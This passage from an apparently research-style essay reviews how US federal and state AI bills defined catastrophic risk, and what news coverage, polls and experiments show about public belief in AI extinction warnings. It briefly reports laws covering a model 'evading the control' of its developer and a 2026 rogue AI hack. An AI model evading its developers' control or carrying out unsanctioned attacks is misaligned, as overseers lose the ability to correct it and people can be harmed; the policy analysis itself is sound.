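The senators did not adopt the main suggestion. In December 2024 they and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold and added radiological weapons to the list of dangers. A new office in the Commerce Department would review models before release, but its standards for adversarial testing could "only address" the listed weapons and cyberattacks. But the bill also required the office to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years, which might have allowed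 it to address loss of control later.

The bill's findings cite the Defense Department, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the National Counterterrorism Center for evidence of the danger. They also cite the September 2023 hearing at which Jeff Alstott of RAND testified, but do not name him or RAND.

Advocates and sponsors described the same bill very differently. *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted the group's head, Brad Carson, calling the bill the first comprehensive legislation on existential risks from AI. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, presented the bill as dealing "exclusively" with national security.

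Hassan had also co-sponsored the 2022 Act, which defined human extinction, but the bill she backed two years later left that definition out. Under the Act, officials only had to make plans, while the bill could have kept a company's product off the market. A power like that has to be based on dangers that officials can test for. The bill was introduced in the last two weeks of that Congress and expired when it ended.

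### After Biden's order

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A second order that week, reproduced by CustomsMobile, revoked other AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and called for AI free of "engineered social agendas". Neither order mentioned effective altruism.

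The states then took the lead. California's SB 53, which Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the New York text. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures "more than fifty people" or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

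- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and usually within 15 days in California. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

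California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois also takes effect in 2027.

SB 53 names much the same dangers as SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, but requires far less of developers. They don't need outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. Industry lobbying weakened the bill, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave a more principled reason in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, saying the new provisions followed the "trust, but verify" approach of Newsom's expert working group. GovAI's *Trust but Verify*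 (2026) describes this approach as making companies disclose evidence about the risks so that legislators can write better-informed rules later.

The first big test of SB 53 exposed a gap in the law. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI's AI. This is probably because the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on compulsory outside checks, "kill switches" and wider incident reporting. Moses also notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, so SB 53 may face a federal lawsuit.

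Three months before Trump's "hoax" remarks, his administration returned to the subject as a security matter. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". It invites, but does not require, developers to give the government early access to those models. The order asks for 30 days of access, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), which linked the order to fears of "catastrophic AI-enabled cyber risks".

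Jay Obernolte's U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses almost the same definition as the two state laws, including a model that evades control. Unlike those laws, it would count any loss of control as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. The Commerce Department could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, the opposite of what MIRI had recommended.

The bill also deals with the kind of conflict of interest that critics had alleged against RAND and Dan Hendrycks. The outside organisations that check the largest developers would have to report their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry. The bill was still before the House when members left to campaign in the autumn.

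### Which claims did legislators accept?

These texts may show that legislators accepted the warnings about AI once they could separate them from the people who had issued them, or that they accepted only the parts that national-security officials already believed. Laws about AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks are consistent with both explanations, so they can't be used to choose between them. Loss of control is a better test, because alignment researchers had done far more than security agencies to draw attention to it.

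| Text | Extinction | AI escaping control | AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | Yes | Not named | Not named | Law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | No | No | No | Never enacted |
| Biden's order, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Rescinded in 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Endorsed, not binding |
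| EU AI Act, 2024 | No | Yes, in a recital | Yes, in a recital | Law |
| Romney-led bill, 2024 | No | No | Yes | Died in committee |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Yes | Yes | Law |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Before the House in autumn 2026 |

The security reading fits the Romney-led bill very well and Trump's June order fairly well, but it fits the other texts poorly. The US federal government, the EU, California and New York all included loss of control in their texts after the FTX scandal, and most did so after the OpenAI crisis too.

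The needs of enforcement explain the disappearance of extinction from the wording more simply than a defeat for the warnings does. A law that punishes companies needs a harm that a prosecutor can prove in court, and extinction could never be one. A threshold of more than 50 deaths covers extinction as well as many lesser disasters. Legislators could vote for that definition whether they were terrified of extinction or thought it was nonsense. The wording therefore shows which dangers they were willing to regulate, but not how likely they thought the worst outcome was.

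It is also unclear how far the claims were ever separated from the people making them. RAND was receiving money from Open Philanthropy when its staff worked on Biden's order. Some officials may have heard the loss-of-control argument from the same network as before, presented by people with a defence background. That would still be a kind of acceptance, but it would depend partly on officials not knowing or not caring who had paid.

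California offers the closest comparison, because the same senator wrote two bills about similar dangers and both reached Governor Newsom. The second had the backing of experts Newsom had chosen, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the first. It also required much less of developers. Either change could explain why Newsom signed it, but he had already accepted the danger in his 2024 veto message, so the lighter requirements probably mattered more than the experts' backing.

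## News coverage, polls and message experiments

Most of the evidence so far concerns individual scandals, hearings or bills. Researchers have also counted news articles over several years, repeated the same poll questions, and tested warnings about AI on thousands of people. Few of these studies set out to examine messengers, but their results put an upper limit on estimates of the damage the scandals did.

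### Catastrophe in the news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines which AI dangers journalists write about. The researchers collected English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, kept those from national news outlets, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise every harm each article described. This left 16,312 articles from 157 outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o then sorted the harms into categories that two of the researchers had first tried out by hand on 1,060 examples.

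| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses, deception and election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as bias and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images and hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

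An article could fall into more than one category. Seven times as many articles mentioned societal harms as mentioned existential risk, so in these outlets coverage of extinction did not displace coverage of present harms, contrary to the ethics camp's fears.

The 7.2% leaves out part of catastrophic risk, because instructions for making chemical and biological weapons counted as content safety. GPT-4o also made mistakes, though it found at least 70% of the harms that the human coders had placed in each of the six categories.

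Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones, in 9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%. The difference would probably have gone the other way if conservative editors had dismissed AI catastrophe as a disgraced Democratic donor's cause. However, the count doesn't distinguish columns that mock the idea of extinction from sympathetic interviews. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so their sample provides little evidence about the subscription newspapers that many congressional aides read.

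*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second study by the same researchers, looks more closely at politics. It covers 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period, including 7,893 from 69 American outlets. About 20% of the American articles mentioned failures or limitations of AI systems, a category that includes dangerous capabilities. Within that category, left-wing outlets tended to publish complaints about ChatGPT's crude guardrails, while right-wing outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control. The paper gives examples of this difference but no separate counts.

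Right-wing American outlets mentioned misuse of AI in 43.1% of articles, and left-wing ones in 36.2%. By misuse, right-wing outlets often meant the government making AI "woke", while left-wing outlets often meant the spread of far-right propaganda. Very few left-wing articles mentioned terrorists getting advice on biological weapons, although legislators had repeatedly included that danger in bills.

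Neither study, nor any other known content analysis, coded whether an article mentioned effective altruism, FTX or the funding of the people it quoted, so nobody knows how often journalists reported a warning together with a tie that might discredit it. Both studies also pool nearly three years of coverage, so they cannot show whether coverage changed after the collapse of FTX or the OpenAI crisis.

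Such a study would need to code articles like Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In January 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half of whom put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5% or more. The article reported that Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism had supported the group, and that some researchers questioned the results because of these ties.

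Some of the critics it quoted had better objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because some questions told people to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at every task. Anyone can check that objection by reading the questions, regardless of who funded the survey. Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited took part, and Margaret Mitchell suspected that respondents were more junior. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, by contrast, said that "EA's reputation is deteriorating, and backlash is coming", which has no bearing on whether the survey was accurate. A researcher coding news coverage would have to separate articles that merely name a funder from those that connect the funder to a particular fault in the work.

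### Concern about AI since 2021

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare. In one useful series, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Their concern could be about anything from privacy to unemployment.

YouGov comes closer to catastrophic risk when it asks people how worried they are that AI could wipe out humanity. It put this question to 20,810 adults five days after the pause letter (YouGov, 2023) and to another 1,989 on the Monday of the OpenAI crisis (YouGov, 2023). Later figures are in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, which reports YouGov's late 2024 survey, and in YouGov (2025). In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI.

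| Year | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | No figure | |
| 2022 | 38% | No figure | FTX fails and ChatGPT appears (November) |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% (3 April), 43% (20 November) | Pause letter (March), OpenAI crisis (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% (27 November to 3 December) | |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% (March), 43% (June) | |
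| 2026 | 52% (June) | 41% (March, "a technology") | |

The polling series on extinction risk starts too late to measure the effect of the FTX fraud. Pew's measure of general concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as people got used to ChatGPT, so any damage from the fraud was too small to stop that rise.

There is one small measure of extinction fears from just after the bankruptcy. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, asked people to name three events that could wipe out humanity in the next century. About 7% mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023. The comparison is rough because the first sample included Dutch people and the second was entirely American.

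The pause letter may have raised concern, since the poll that followed it has the highest figure in the series. But the series has no earlier figure for comparison, and the question came last of three, so the first two may have influenced the answers. When YouGov asked about other dangers later that month, at least four worried more people than AI did.

The poll of 20 November 2023 came too early to capture the effect of the OpenAI crisis, because the board had fired Sam Altman only three days before and the commentary blaming effective altruists had barely begun. A year later concern had fallen by 7 points, more than chance would normally produce with samples of this size. Of all the poll results, this drop is the most plausible sign of damage from a scandal.

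Guilt by association could explain the timing of the 7-point drop, but not most of its size. Only 1–2% of Americans could give a roughly correct description of effective altruism in 2024. Even if all of them had feared extinction before the crisis and stopped because of it, they would account for at most 2 of the 7 points. Some people may have picked up the mockery of "doomers" without learning the movement's name, but that would be ridicule of the claim as much as guilt by association.

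Concern about extinction then rose again, from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, although nothing had happened to restore the movement's reputation. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Fear of extinction seems to have followed people's overall feelings about the technology.

Other poll series show different timing. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before becoming less favourable in 2026. That year, nearly four in ten adults said AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of British and American polls, found mixed evidence on whether opinion was becoming more positive or negative.

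Fears of extinction became more partisan before the Trump administration attacked effective altruism in September 2026. In an August 2023 YouGov poll of registered voters, reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In the March 2026 survey about "a technology", 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The two questions differ too much to compare the overall levels, but the 9-point gap had opened six months before the Pentagon's slogan about "Americanism", so the slogan cannot have created it. By the time of the March survey, David Sacks had complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump had been promoting the AI industry for more than a year.

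### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, the share of Americans who seemed to fear extinction ranged from under half to more than three-quarters, depending on the question. Respondents to an August poll had only to say whether AI "could someday" be a threat, and someone who thinks the chance is 1% can truthfully say yes. YouGov usually asks how concerned people are, and the answers combine how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be.

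*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 voters in a July 2023 poll agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence calling extinction risk a global priority. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, commissioned the poll. The institute was open about the wording, but voters were asked to approve of a priority without being told what trade-offs it would involve.

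About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in 2024. Awareness of effective altruism is highest among the well educated, so damage to the movement's reputation would produce roughly this pattern. However, the students also differed from the average voter in age, politics and experience with AI, and nobody asked them what they thought of the movement.

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, American respondents put the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment at 24% on average. The median was 11%, and a minority who gave very high numbers raised the average. People who chose from ranges gave lower answers than those who typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because two of the ranges were "under 1%" and "1–5%".

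Polls usually find more worry about nearer harms than about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, and 77% were concerned that people could use it to stir up political chaos. A campaigner can therefore find a large majority worried about almost any harm from AI. Pew and YouGov polls are more useful for tracking trends because they repeat their questions regardless of which side the answers help.

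Some pollsters have asked about messengers directly. In an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the pause letter, one in five American adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Others trusted sources including AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. People who knew little about AI were more likely to rely on the companies that make it. The institute is a nonprofit that issues warnings about AI, so it had an interest in these results. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* is less encouraging for advocates, because it found that Americans viewed AI science and the people who do it more negatively than climate science.

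These answers are about types of people rather than specific warnings. A voter who says they trust university researchers may still believe a company's warning, or may never notice who issued it.

### What happens when people read a warning

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 10,800 participants. The experiments tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about harms that are already happening. In February, May and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening lines, one group about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content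 would vary.

The extinction headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause such a disaster. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses.

The strongest sign of distraction came from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed significance after the correction. The third study, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. In every group, people still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

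This is good evidence against the ethics camp's complaint as a claim about individual readers, but it doesn't address the other form of the complaint, that discussion of extinction takes up money and political time. For example, a senator could still worry about biased software but use the month's only AI hearing to discuss rogue AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

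People can also believe a warning without wanting to act on it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups.

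Because the method forces people to choose between messages, it ranks them without measuring how well any of them works. Existential risk could come last and still persuade some people to act. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, and they think existential risk is real, so the result was unwelcome to them in one way, though it also supported the campaign strategy they recommend.

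One proposed explanation for the poor performance of the extinction messages is the way people think about death, exponential growth and dangers they have never experienced. None of the messages mentioned a scandal or a donor, so people can find warnings of extinction unpersuasive for reasons unrelated to anyone's reputation.

AI Impacts ran a rougher test with about 570 people in four rounds. Participants estimated the chance of disaster, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 left them unchanged. In the main round of 500 people, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

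One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, and people rated it the third most compelling. With only about 45 people for each argument, the ranking of the rest is not very reliable. But the effect of the counterarguments suggests that a sceptic at a hearing could undo much of a witness's persuasive effect by answering the argument, without mentioning who funds the witness.

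The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader of the post offered a better explanation than distrust of the experts. The argument told people that experts gave extinction a "substantial" chance, such as 5%, but half the participants had started at 11% or more. Anyone in that half who trusted the experts completely would have become less worried. Advocates who quote the 5% figure may therefore be reassuring the public.

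### Before and after, without a control group

Three other studies measured people's opinions before and after a warning but had no comparison group. Some of the change they found may come from asking the same question twice, or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to hear.

The Existential Risk Observatory ran two message experiments. In the first, 500 Americans and Dutch people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they read an article or watched a video. In the second, in April 2023, seven groups of 50 Americans each saw a different news item. Afterwards, 52% of those who read The Economist ranked AI higher among likely causes of extinction, compared with about 30% of those who saw Fox News. More than 80% of the Economist group had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55–62%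 of the Fox groups.

The observatory suggested that reputable outlets are more persuasive. However, each outlet ran a different story, so the story may have mattered more than the outlet. Of the two TIME articles, Eliezer Yudkowsky's, which had drawn laughter in the White House press room a few weeks earlier, raised the average estimate by 11 points, more than any other item. The other raised it by about 4, so trust in the magazine cannot explain the difference. The Fox video raised the estimate about as much as the Economist item did.

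Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience twice at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

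| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

People who choose to attend a talk on human extinction from AI are not typical of the public, and half of this audience already thought disaster about as likely as not. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who disliked the talk may have been the most likely to leave. The speaker also co-wrote the study. Still, people new to the arguments changed their views most, which would matter for politicians, many of whom first heard these arguments in 2023. The change among experts is based on two people, too few to show that knowledge makes people less worried, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that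 the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned.

### When only the messenger changes

To measure the effect of a messenger, researchers have to attribute the same message to different sources, as Hovland and Weiss did with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. No published experiment is known to have done this for a warning of AI catastrophe, or to have disclosed the funder of one to a random half of readers.

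The most closely related experiment is about electricity. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans, in four groups, a short text saying that AI either helps or harms the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. A fifth group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

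| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures are changes relative to the group that read nothing. The content changed people's responses a lot, but the messenger made almost no difference. Of the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger clearly affected only one, a preference for refrigerators with AI.

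Messengers can still matter when their reputations differ more than these two did. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientists' authority, and neither messenger had a bad reputation or anything to gain. Hovland and Weiss found a large difference when they compared a source that nearly all their students trusted with one that almost none did. The AI result suggests that swapping one respectable messenger for another has little effect. It did not test the effect of making a messenger disreputable, which is what the critics of effective altruism were trying to do.

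A Chinese experiment used a wider range of sources. For the dataset *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang (2026) showed 635 adults a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources: scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. Zhang published the raw data in June 2026 without summarizing the results. Comparing ratings for the company and the scientists could show whether a commercial interest lowers credibility, but each source had only about 106 participants, and none of the sources was disgraced.

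### The missing experiment

A better experiment would give everyone the same warning from the same computer scientist and vary only what they learn about the scientist's funding. One group would learn nothing about it, while the others would read that the money came from a university, from a foundation whose donor supports effective altruism, or from Sam Bankman-Fried before his conviction for fraud. Because any mention of money may make readers suspicious, the effect of the association would be the difference between the university group and the last two groups.

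The experiment should also use both an argument that readers can check for themselves and a laboratory test that they have to take on trust. Readers have a good reason to care about the donor only with the test. If belief fell equally for both warnings, readers would be rejecting the claim because of its author's associations.

Combining four kinds of funding with two kinds of warning gives eight groups, and a ninth would read nothing. If about half of readers consider AI catastrophe a serious risk, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 14,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point drop. Comparing the size of the drop between the two warnings would take about 28,000 people, more than two and a half times the number that Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Researchers would also need to confirm that a single reading can change opinions. *Does Anthropomorphic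 Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a set of "Doomsday" articles for that purpose.

Such an experiment would measure how learning of the tie affects people, but most of the public has never heard of it. If learning of it lowered belief by 10 points, and 2% of Americans knew, national belief would be only 0.2 points lower, too little for any poll to detect. In an office where 30% of the staff knew, the same effect would lower average belief by 3 points.

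Testing legislators and their aides would therefore be more informative, and some of them answer surveys. *How new issues become polarized*, which combined a survey of legislators with case studies, found broad support for AI policy in both parties before either had a settled position. But there are few legislators to recruit, and with 200 people in each of two groups, researchers could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 14 points.
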